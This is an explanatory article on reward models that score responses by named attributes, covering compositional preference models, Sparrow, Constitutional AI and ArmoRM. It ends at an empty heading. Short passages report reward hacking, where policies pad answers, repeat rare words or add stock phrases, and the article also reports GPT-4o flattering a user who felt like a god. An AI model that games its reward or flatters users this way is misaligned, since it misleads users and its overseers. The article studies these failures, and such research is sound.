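# Reward models built from attributes that language models propose or score

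## Reward models and the idea of scoring by named attributes

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an AI assistant's response and returns a score for how good the response is. Companies that build chatbots use these scores to pick the best of several responses and to train the chatbot itself. Most reward models are slightly modified language models. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their picks. Training an assistant with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

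An ordinary reward model outputs a score with no explanation. Researchers have also built reward models that first score a response on several attributes and then combine those scores into the reward. The attributes are properties named in ordinary language, such as "gives enough detail". A language model may choose the attributes, score them, or both.

### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry formula

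Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better, which is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Records of these choices are called preference data. Each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the one the rater chose. Some developers also ask raters how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but they mostly discard the strength before training and keep only the choice.

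Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response labelled as preferred is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Sometimes it is not even better. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, includes a request to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A rater who must choose between "red" and "green" will produce a meaningless label. Language models can also label responses, at far lower cost than human raters. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but systematically biased.

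To turn choices into scores, most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R(y1) and R(y2) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Then

p(y1 preferred) = σ(R(y1) − R(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the result can serve as a probability. Suppose the first response has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first response about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1 because only the difference matters, so a single reward means little on its own.

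Training adjusts the model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the first response and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole dataset, which often contains many thousands of pairs.

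If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula cannot reproduce all three preferences, because scores always put the responses in one order.

### Choosing and training with a reward

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. A language model, called the policy in this role, writes n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward without changing the policy. If four responses earn rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first.

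In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the size of the drift. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute during training but adds none when the model answers, whereas best-of-n selection takes extra compute for every answer because the system must write and score n responses. Developers can combine the two methods, and they also use reward models to filter training data.

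### What a single score hides

In both uses, the user gets more of whatever the reward model rewards, but with an ordinary reward model it is hard to find out what that is. Publishing the preference data does not solve the problem because, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI*, no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. The model itself outputs only a single number computed from a very large set of parameters. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, call this a particular problem for preferences such as helpfulness, which combine many separate qualities.

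The opacity matters more because the scores can be wrong. A reward model learns from limited data, and it can pick up accidental patterns in that data along with real preferences. The standard example is length. Longer responses often win comparisons because they contain more, so a reward model may learn to favor length itself. A policy trained on this reward then pads its answers. Lambert mentions stranger cases, in which policies learn to repeat rare words that happen to raise the score.

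Overoptimization means optimizing for a reward so much that the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. Reward hacking is the behaviour that causes this, such as padding an answer because longer answers get a higher reward.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, and the fault lies in the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a second reward model as a stand-in for the true judge, and found that its score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines overoptimization as the regime where more of the learned reward means less of the true one,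 so only the fall would count under that definition.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users to an extreme degree. When one user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, the model endorsed the idea. Lambert uses the case to illustrate how preference data that favour supportive answers over accurate ones can reinforce such behaviour. If the reward model is opaque, developers have little chance of noticing this kind of bias before training begins.

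### Scoring by named attributes

Suppose a user asks how to sleep better. One response is a single sentence advising a regular bedtime, no caffeine late in the day, and a quiet, dark bedroom. The other is a plan with headings, a list of things to do tonight, a list of daily habits with a reason for each, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists. Raters could reasonably disagree about which is better. A reward model that makes a holistic judgment would return one overall score for each response, with no reasons for the scores.

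An attribute-based reward model breaks the verdict up. In this invented example it scores each response from 0 to 10 on three attributes and multiplies each score by a weight:

| Attribute | Weight | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough detail | 0.4 | 4 | 9 |
| Is easy to read | 0.3 | 9 | 6 |
| Is too long | −0.2 | 1 | 6 |
| Reward | | 4.1 | 4.2 |

The table shows that the long response scores slightly higher because its extra detail just outweighs its length and heavier layout. With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 52% of raters would choose it. A developer who thinks the assistant rambles could change the weight on "is too long" from −0.2 to −0.3. The short response would then score higher, 4.0 to 3.6, and the formula would predict that 60% of raters would choose it.

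Building such a model involves three jobs. The proposer chooses the attributes, the scorer judges how strongly a response shows each one, and the combiner turns the scores into a single reward. A human, a language model or a regression (a statistical procedure that fits weights to predict an outcome) can do each job, although a regression can choose attributes only by pruning an existing list.

| Job | Human | Language model | Regression |
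|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Writes the list by hand | Writes criteria after reading a prompt or some examples | Drops attributes that add little to the prediction |
| Scorer | Judges whether a response breaks a stated rule | Rates the response when asked, say, how readable it is | Predicts a rating from the activity inside a network |
| Combiner | Sets the weights, or takes a plain average | Writes an importance weight next to each criterion | Fits the weights to preference data |

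Real systems divide the work of proposing, scoring and combining attributes in different ways. In the compositional preference models of Go and colleagues, humans propose the attributes, a language model scores responses on them and a regression combines the scores. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to score the attributes and a small network to combine the scores, with new weights for every prompt. With rubrics, which are lists of criteria usually written for one prompt, a language model may do nearly all the work.

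It is useful to separate choosing the attributes, scoring them, and weighting the scores, because each step can fail on its own. If a long response wins when it should lose, the list may lack an attribute for appropriate length, the scorer may count bullet points as detail, or the weights may be wrong. Each problem needs a different fix, since better weights won't repair a scorer that scores attributes incorrectly.

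One claim advocates make for attributes is that they are easier to inspect. A person can check the answer to "is this text easy to read?" more easily than the answer to "is this text preferable?", and can see which attribute decided a comparison.

Reward models built from named attributes are also easier to correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward based 40% on helpfulness and 60% on length. Someone who can see this split can diagnose the bias and, if the weights are adjustable, move all the weight to helpfulness. In practice, changing the weights is not enough. Wang and colleagues found that most of their attribute scores rose with length, so a system could drop the length attribute and still reward length through the others. They had to subtract a separate length penalty from each score.

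Rewards built from attributes are also supposed to be harder to exploit. Go and colleagues reason that a standard reward model can fit any accidental pattern in its data, while their combiner has only 14 weights to fit, attached to features that people chose because they seemed meaningful, so it is less likely to fit such patterns. This argument applies less well to the scorer, which is still a large language model with errors of its own, and a policy might learn to write text that merely looks detailed. A reward can be readable and still be easy to game, so evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

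### Named attributes and latent features

Researchers have also tried to make the internal representations of reward models understandable. A network represents a text as a long list of numbers, which individually rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each of these latent features corresponds to one idea.

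*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model so that a user can trace a score to a few features. The model needs only ordinary preference data, not ratings of separate attributes. *SAFER* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model, rates the features for relevance to safety, and labels those with the top rating as safety-related.

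In this kind of work, features are selected first and named afterwards. *SparseRM* (2025) selected the features of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it model that best separated preferred from rejected responses on a test of truthfulness, then took descriptions of the top ten from a public database. Feature 4128 was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and feature 11930 as "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Only four of the ten related directly to whether a statement is correct.

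With named attributes, someone first writes a description such as "is factually correct", and the scorer then tries to measure it. The list can leave out something that raters care about, because nobody thought of it. Latent features may capture what such a list would miss, since they come from the network itself, but people label them afterward by guessing what each feature responds to, and the guess may be wrong or too simple.

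### History: rules and constitutions

The idea of spelling out what a dialogue model should do predates attribute-based reward models. Two systems from 2022 used early forms of it.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Its developers wrote 23 short rules for it, including "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters received one rule at a time and tried to get the chatbot to break it. The team used the results to train a rule model, which read a conversation and the text of a rule and estimated the probability of a violation. A separate model predicted which responses people preferred overall. In reinforcement learning, a fixed formula calculated the reward by adding the preference score to the average of the rule scores. The rules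 served as attributes that people proposed and a trained language model scored.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Both parts of the reward mattered, because when the team trained on preferences alone, people liked the responses more but the model broke more rules. Sparrow did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice, and the team had collected less data on these. Glaese and colleagues stress that they did not aim for a complete set of rules.

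Sparrow chose among eight candidate responses by multiplying each one's preference score by the geometric mean of its rule scores. A response that scored a perfect 1 on 22 rules and 0.01 on the last, a near-certain violation, would still have a geometric mean of about 0.82. Sparrow could therefore choose a response that broke a rule if its preference score was high enough.

Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, replaced human judgments of harm with a language model's. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. A language model then read the principle and two responses and indicated which response fitted better. The researchers trained a single preference model on about 183,000 of these comparisons and some 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. This method let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. Anyone could read the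 principles, but the reward was again one number with no breakdown, and the policy could still exploit it. Models trained too long on this reward added stock phrases to their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) examined how finely to divide such a list, comparing principles aimed at particular bad traits with a single instruction to do what is best for humanity. In all of this work, people still wrote the principles. Go and colleagues also picked their attributes by hand, but they ended their paper by suggesting that language models might discover the attributes as well as score them.

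## Compositional preference models

The compositional preference model is about the simplest reward model that scores named attributes and learns their weights. Go and colleagues released it in 2023 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. A general-purpose language model scores the attributes without further training, so the preference data affects only the 14 weights.

### The attributes and their scores

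Go and colleagues wrote 13 attributes by hand and used the same list for every prompt. Eight are good qualities: the response is helpful, specific, factually correct, relevant, easy to understand, easy to read and detailed enough, and it grasps what the user meant. Five are faults: the response is biased, repetitive or too long, or it fails to consider the user's context or individual preferences. They added a fourteenth attribute, the length of the response, which a program can count, because it helped on one of their two datasets.

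Each of the 13 attributes has its own prompt. For "enough detail", the scorer is given the conversation and rates whether the assistant's reply "provides enough detail to be helpful", using a single number from 1 ("too little detail") to 10 ("very detailed"). Go and colleagues take the most probable answer instead of sampling one, so the same response always gets the same score.

For the five attributes that name faults, a high score means the fault is absent. A response that scores 10 on "too long" is not too long, so a positive weight on that attribute rewards responses that avoid excess length. Anyone who reads only the attribute names and weights will interpret these five weights as the opposite of what they mean.

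Raw scores on different attributes are not comparable. If a scorer gives nearly every response a 7 or an 8 for readability but spreads its factuality scores from 1 to 10, a one-point difference means much more for readability. Go and colleagues therefore standardize each attribute's scores by subtracting their average over the training data and dividing by their standard deviation, so that 0 is an average score and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The factuality scores in their printed examples fit an average of about 4 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a raw score of 10 becomes roughly 1.7 and a raw score of 2 becomes roughly −0.6.

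### From scores to a predicted choice

Write r(y) for the list of 14 standardized scores of a response y, and λ for the list of 14 weights. The model predicts that a rater will prefer y1 to y2 with probability

p = σ(⟨λ, r(y1) − r(y2)⟩).

The angle brackets denote the sum of the score differences, each multiplied by its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward R(y) = ⟨λ, r(y)⟩, so a response that is average on every attribute has a reward of 0. Training adjusts only λ, not a whole network.

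Fitting λ is an ordinary logistic regression. For each pair in the preference data, the inputs are the 14 score differences and the target is the response the person chose. Many of the attributes overlap (a helpful response is usually also relevant), so very different sets of weights can fit the data about equally well. Go and colleagues add a penalty for large weights (regularization). To choose the penalty's type and strength, they repeatedly fitted the model to four fifths of the training data and checked it on the remaining fifth. Some penalties set weak weights to exactly zero, which drops those attributes from the list, but none of the weights that Go and colleagues report for their first dataset is zero.

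The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so detail counts as much when it scores a joke as when it scores an answer to a medical question. Wang and colleagues' network avoids this limit by setting new weights for each prompt, but this makes the combiner harder to interpret.

### A worked example

One example in the paper is a question about what a person can create with Java programming. The first answer is a sentence explaining that Java is a language for making applications that run on a computer, and the second is "Robots". Go and colleagues print five of the 14 scores that GPT-3.5 gave each answer. The table combines them with the weights from the same model.

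| Attribute | Weight | Java sentence | "Robots" | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.23 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.42 |
| Readability | 0.184 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.00 |
| Considers context | 0.043 | 2.117 | −0.239 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | | 0.93 |

Since σ(0.93) is about 0.72, these five attributes alone give the sentence a 72% chance of winning. Nearly half of its lead comes from factuality. The two answers differ even more on context, but that attribute's weight is so small that it adds little.

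The paper does not report the other nine scores. Those attributes account for more than a third of the total weight (ignoring signs), so the full model's prediction could differ noticeably. Length has a weight of 0.101 and would favour the sentence.

A figure of 72% is modest for such a lopsided pair, partly because GPT-3.5 gave "Robots" an above-average score for helpfulness and partly because all the weights are small. Small weights would be expected if the human choices are noisy or if the 14 scores predict them only weakly.

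### The 2023 experiments

Go and colleagues took 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains people's comparisons of replies by an AI assistant. SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, contains replies that people wrote to Reddit posts. The team used two scorers, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google with three billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL on the same data as a conventional reward model. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, the comparison is fair because the two methods differ only in how they use the same base model and data.

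The models used in these tests are small and old. Flan-T5-Large, the policy that wrote the test responses, has 780 million parameters, and some of its responses are barely answers. Asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star, it produced a full but mistaken sentence on one attempt and the single word "angel" on another. A reward model can do well on these responses by telling answers from fragments, so its success is little evidence of how it would rank two competent answers from a current assistant.

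The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring both responses in 20,000 pairs on 13 attributes takes 520,000 prompts. Choosing the best of 16 responses takes 208 prompts, while a conventional reward model would need 16 passes. Go and colleagues say they did not test the GPT-3.5 version on more than 16 responses per question because their computing resources were limited.

### Agreement between models fitted to different halves

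If a reward model has learned chance patterns in its training data, a second model of the same type, fitted to different data, should give different scores. Go and colleagues fitted two models of each type, A and B, to separate halves of the data, 10,000 pairs each. The policy generated up to 256 responses to each of 100 new prompts. For each prompt, they took the response that A scored highest and measured how far B's score for it fell below A's.

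The gap widened for conventional models as the number of responses grew, but stayed much smaller for compositional models. The team repeated the test with 100 to 10,000 training pairs. Compositional models agreed with each other consistently once they had more than about 500 pairs, while conventional models agreed poorly, especially when data was scarce.

Much of this agreement follows from the design, because A and B use the same scorer and can differ only in their 14 weights. If both used the same hand-set weights, they would agree perfectly and could still both be wrong. The test cannot detect the scorer's errors because they enter both scores, so the result is not evidence that the rewards are accurate. It does matter to a developer with a few hundred human judgments, who can expect the fitted weights to depend little on which judgments were collected.

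A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. Go and colleagues selected responses using conventional reward models that other developers had trained on larger and more varied data, then checked how closely their own models' scores matched those of these reference models. The compositional models matched them more closely than the conventional model trained on 10,000 pairs did. They were also more robust to overoptimization in an experiment that used the reference models in place of human judges.

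### Win rates

Go and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of 16 responses. To measure the quality of the chosen response, they had Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, compare it with one drawn at random from the same 16. A reward model that chose at random would win half the time.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 as scorer | 0.810 | 0.672 |
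| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL as scorer | 0.742 (0.034) | 0.580 (0.045) |
| Conventional, Flan-T5-XL, same data | 0.588 (0.030) | 0.564 (0.037) |
| Conventional, reference model with more data | 0.829 (0.050) | 0.619 (0.060) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors over ten runs. The GPT-3.5 figures come from a single run and have none.

On HH-RLHF, the compositional model with Flan-T5-XL beats the conventional model built on the same network by 0.154, far more than the variation between runs. On SHP the lead is only 0.016, well within the error. The evidence that the method outperforms fine-tuning the same model therefore comes from HH-RLHF alone.

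No human judged any of these comparisons, which Go and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They chose Claude 2 as the judge because it had played no part in the scoring, which guards against a judge that shares the scorer's tendencies. But they prompted it to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", and all four qualities are on the compositional model's attribute list. The conventional model had to learn what the raters cared about from their choices alone. This match between the attribute list and the judge's instructions could explain part of the compositional model's lead.

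### How much of the gain comes from decomposition

A compositional preference model splits a judgment into attributes and uses a language model to score them, whereas a conventional preference model learns to predict choices from scratch. An ablation in the paper's appendix helps to separate the effects of these two differences by measuring the win rate with fewer attributes. Go and colleagues started with "helpfulness" alone and added the other attributes in order of their weights, using Flan-T5-XL as the scorer and HH-RLHF as the data.

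| Number of attributes | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness only) | 0.707 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

Rating helpfulness alone is effectively a holistic judgment. With only one attribute, there is nothing to weigh it against, and any positive weight picks the same winning response. A three-billion-parameter model that simply rated helpfulness from 1 to 10 therefore made almost no use of the human choices, yet it reached 0.707. The same model fine-tuned on those choices reached 0.588.

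That step accounts for about three quarters of the compositional model's lead. The other 13 attributes add 0.035, roughly the size of the standard error on either figure. Go and colleagues read the increase as a sign that decomposition brings an additional benefit. It may, but the data are also compatible with no benefit at all. The peak at six attributes is no firmer. They suggest that overlap between the attributes may explain why 14 do slightly worse than six, and the difference of 0.012 is too small to need an explanation. (The paper gives the number of runs behind these averages as five in one place and ten in another.)

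Even a real gain from extra attributes might come mostly from breaking ties, not from what the attributes measure. Sixteen responses cannot all get different marks on a ten-point scale, so several will often tie for the highest helpfulness score, and adding more scores breaks the ties. Averaging several helpfulness ratings, or asking for the rating in differently worded prompts, could have a similar effect. The ablation does not rule out this explanation.

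Go and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning did so badly because the conventional model had too little data, while a prompted model can draw on everything it learned in its general training. The reference model's score supports this explanation. It is also a conventional reward model, and with more data it reached 0.829, above every compositional model on HH-RLHF. The 2023 results are therefore good evidence for prompting a language model when preference data is scarce, but much weaker evidence for splitting its judgment into 14 parts.

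The choice of scorer mattered more than the number of attributes. Win rates rose steadily as the Flan-T5 scorer grew from 80 million to three billion parameters, and switching to GPT-3.5 added another 0.068 on HH-RLHF, though in a single run. Go and colleagues tested helpfulness alone only with Flan-T5-XL, so their results do not show whether a more capable scorer benefits from rating several attributes instead of one.

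The wording of the prompts mattered less. The team had GPT-3.5 paraphrase all the attribute descriptions, changing "is too long", for example, to "is concise and avoids unnecessary length". With the new prompts, the win rate fell from 0.742 to 0.717 (standard error 0.023), a drop small enough to be chance. The test covered only one set of paraphrases and kept the same attributes.

### Tests with newer scorers

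In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) reran the 14-attribute model with GPT-4 as the scorer. They mainly wanted to know whether automatically found attributes could replace the handwritten ones, and used the original list as the baseline. This baseline predicted 68.9% of human choices correctly on HH-RLHF and 65.9% on SHP, where guessing would give 50%. Its win rates over randomly drawn responses were 81% and 56.2%, respectively.

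The 81% matches the GPT-3.5 result from 2023, and the SHP figure is lower. The policy was again a small Flan-T5 model, but the judge this time was GPT-4 Turbo with a different prompt, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. GPT-4 Turbo is also closely related to the scorer, a pairing that Go and colleagues deliberately avoided. Bravansky and colleagues compared lists of attributes with one another and did not fine-tune a conventional model on the same pairs, so their results do not show whether the 2023 advantage still holds.

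The researchers repeated the half-data test, and the results were less reassuring. Models fitted to different halves began to diverge on HH-RLHF only when the number of responses was large, but on SHP they diverged from about four responses onward. A short list of weights evidently does not guarantee stability on every dataset. The most stable model on SHP used just five attributes, which the researchers explained by noisy preference pairs that let models with more attributes fit the noise.

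Their automatically found lists also show that higher accuracy doesn't always bring a higher win rate. Going from 5 attributes to 50 raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 63.6% to 68.1%, while the win rate fell from 83% to 80%. The extra attributes helped predict what people had chosen but didn't help pick better responses, at least as measured by the judging model.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares one overall judgment with a weighted set of measures. Its system has a language model write criteria for a task, adds suitable measures from a library of 48, and uses regression to fit weights to human ratings. It needs only about 80 ratings. One test used HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot responses that people rated for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The figures below are Kendall correlations with those human ratings. A Kendall correlation measures how well two rankings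 agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini as scorer | Qwen3-32B as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment | 0.259 | 0.334 |
| Three attributes, weights set by the model | 0.255 | 0.260 |
| AutoMetrics | 0.324 | 0.342 |

With the weaker scorer, the fitted combination is clearly better than a single judgment. With Qwen3-32B, a stronger open model from 2025, its lead shrinks to 0.008, which is within the margin of error. Splitting the judgment into three attributes with weights not fitted to human ratings didn't improve results with one scorer and made them worse with the other.

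AutoMetrics also draws on a library of existing measures, so its results don't isolate the effect of decomposition. The best single measure in the library scored 0.327 on HelpSteer2 by itself, which may account for the improvement over GPT-4o-mini's judgment. Product descriptions are a better test because no existing measure did well on them (the best scored 0.193). On that task, AutoMetrics scored 0.382 with Qwen3-32B, against 0.272 for a single judgment, but the single judgment's score has a margin of error of 0.13. Together with the 2023 ablation, these results suggest that decomposition helps somewhat on unusual tasks and with weak scorers, and that a capable model's overall verdict on ordinary helpfulness is hard to beat.

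### Changes to the scorer and the combiner

Asking for a number from 1 to 10 may be the weakest part of the original method. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined overall ratings that language models gave to single responses on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, and the better and worse response in a pair often tied. When a model rated the same response repeatedly, at least one in five ratings differed from its most common one. Go and colleagues always took the most probable number, which hides this instability but doesn't remove it.

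One remedy is to compare responses on each attribute. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show a language model two options and ask which has more of a given attribute, allowing ties. They then fit a separate Bradley-Terry model for each attribute to convert the answers into continuous scores. They found that comparisons consistently gave better ratings than asking the model for a value for each option. Comparisons require more prompts, however, because each option has to appear in several pairs.

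The linear combiner seems to be less of a problem. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten prompted judges score one attribute each, then compared ways of combining the scores. A neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in the target ratings. An additive model, which allows each attribute a nonlinear effect but still sums the effects, explained 57.5%, linear regression 54.4% and a plain average 49.8%. The best single judge explained 35.3%, but it scored only one attribute, so this result doesn't show how well a single judge's overall rating would do. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The gap between linear and nonlinear models might be different for real people's choices.

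### A larger successor

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, keep the weighted sum but use it on a larger scale. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its models into 329 separately scored items, and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored responses on these items. The same models also ranked responses, guided by the constitution, and the researchers derived the weights from those rankings rather than from human choices. High agreement with the rankings would therefore not show that the reward matches what people prefer.

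The rewards were also checked against established neural reward models. On prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, the rewards from Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as often as those models agreed with one another. GPT-OSS's rewards agreed less closely, and agreement was lower on the other tasks.

They also tested the idea that a reward with few, meaningful inputs cannot learn every pattern in its data. They took preference labels for job recommendations and flipped a growing share of them to favor gender stereotypes. Then they fitted conventional and attribute-based reward models to the labels and trained a policy on the responses each one selected. Policies trained with conventional rewards made more stereotyped recommendations as the bias in the labels grew, and the effect carried over to film recommendations. With attribute-based rewards, the share of stereotyped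 recommendations hardly changed.

One item measures whether a response treats comparable people differently because of their gender, but no item records which gender benefits, so no weight can directly reward the stereotype. Other items that happen to correlate with stereotyped answers could still let in some of the bias. Restricting the model to listed items would also keep it from learning a legitimate preference that nobody had listed.

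Gaebler and colleagues chose the best responses from a fixed pool and fine-tuned a policy on them. They did not test whether these rewards would remain reliable under full reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps generating new responses to raise its score.

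## Reward models trained to output several attribute scores

A compositional preference model sends its scorer a separate prompt for every attribute of every response. A reward model trained to output all the attribute scores in a single pass needs less computation to score a response, but people or a language model must first rate thousands of training responses on each attribute. Developers therefore have to choose the attributes before they collect any ratings.

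The main example is ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which Wang and colleagues released in 2024. It learns directly from absolute ratings, which are scores given to single responses, such as 4 out of 5. Developers often convert such ratings into preference pairs instead, but then a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

### Attribute ratings from people and from GPT-4

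Much of this work relies on two datasets. The first is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for which about 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. (Zhilin Wang of NVIDIA is not the Haoxiang Wang who led the work on ArmoRM.) The researchers chose these attributes based partly on earlier studies of summarization and question answering, and they did not regard the list as exhaustive. Complexity means how much expertise it would take to write the response, and they included it because people tend to trust experts.

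The other four ratings together explain 73% of the variation in helpfulness. The remaining 27% could come from careless ratings, from effects that a linear regression misses, or from qualities that the four ratings don't cover. The 73% may be too high, because the same person gave all five ratings, and someone who likes a response may rate it higher on every attribute.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response in *HelpSteer2*, the second version of the dataset. Correctness and helpfulness now had a correlation of 0.943, so correctness leaves only about 11% of the variation in helpfulness unexplained. A model trained on these ratings will have trouble learning separate scores for the two. Raters also agreed much less on some attributes than on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness,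 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Part of the difference arose because the team dropped responses when raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, but not when they disagreed about the other attributes.

Guidelines also influence what raters pay attention to. NVIDIA told its raters to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that stylistic factors came up in only 5.9% of their written reasons for preferring a response.

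*UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters. GPT-4 saw four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 on four attributes chosen by the researchers: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For instruction following, 1 means the response is irrelevant and 5 means it meets every requirement. The dataset also has an overall score. NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues objected to this kind of labelling because nobody had checked GPT-4's ratings against people's, and because OpenAI's terms forbade using its output to develop competing models.

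NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 uses such ratings in the simplest way, by putting a layer with five outputs on top of a language model and training the network to predict the five ratings. These scores have a fixed scale, so a 4 for one prompt is a better rating than a 2 for another, whereas Bradley-Terry rewards are comparable only within a prompt. To get a single reward, HelpSteer2 adds 0.65 times helpfulness, 0.8 times correctness and 0.45 times coherence. NVIDIA chose the weights that best separated good from bad responses on RewardBench, the same benchmark on which it reported the model's accuracy.

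### How ArmoRM computes a reward

ArmoRM starts from an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model based on Meta's Llama-3 8B. Wang and colleagues kept everything except its output layer and froze it, so that further training could not change it. This frozen part, the backbone, turns a prompt x and a response y into a list of 4,096 numbers, f(x, y). A new linear layer then computes 19 scores from the list:

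r_k = w_k · f(x, y), for k = 1 to 19.

Each w_k is a set of 4,096 weights, which the researchers fitted by linear regression to make r_k match the ratings for attribute k. The 19 attributes come from HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and six smaller or more specialized datasets covering code, safety, mathematics and general chat.

| Dataset | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
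| UltraFeedback | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe |
| Prometheus | One score |
| Capybara | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | One score from a judging model |
| Math-Preference | None of its own (adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction following) |

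The team rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. No response has all 19 ratings, so the regression skips the missing ones. Helpfulness appears twice because NVIDIA's raters and GPT-4 followed different guidelines. Some entries, such as UltraFeedback's overall score and Capybara's overall quality, are holistic judgments. If one of them gets most of the weight, the breakdown by attribute explains little about why a response scored as it did.

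A second network, called the gate, sets the weights for each prompt, so that safety can count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with mathematics. The gate takes the backbone's representation of the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights g_k(x), none of them negative, that add up to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = Σ g_k(x) r′_k(x, y),

where r′_k is the attribute score after a correction for verbosity. Since the gate never sees the response, every response to a prompt gets the same weights.

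To train the gate, the researchers froze the 19 scores too and used ten sets of preference pairs. The gate learns to raise the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice, σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected)). The factor β is needed because a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 varies little. If two responses have rewards of 0.62 and 0.60, the formula without β gives the higher-reward response a 50.5% chance of being chosen. With β at its starting value of 100, that chance is 88%. Training adjusts β along with the gate.

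### The verbosity correction

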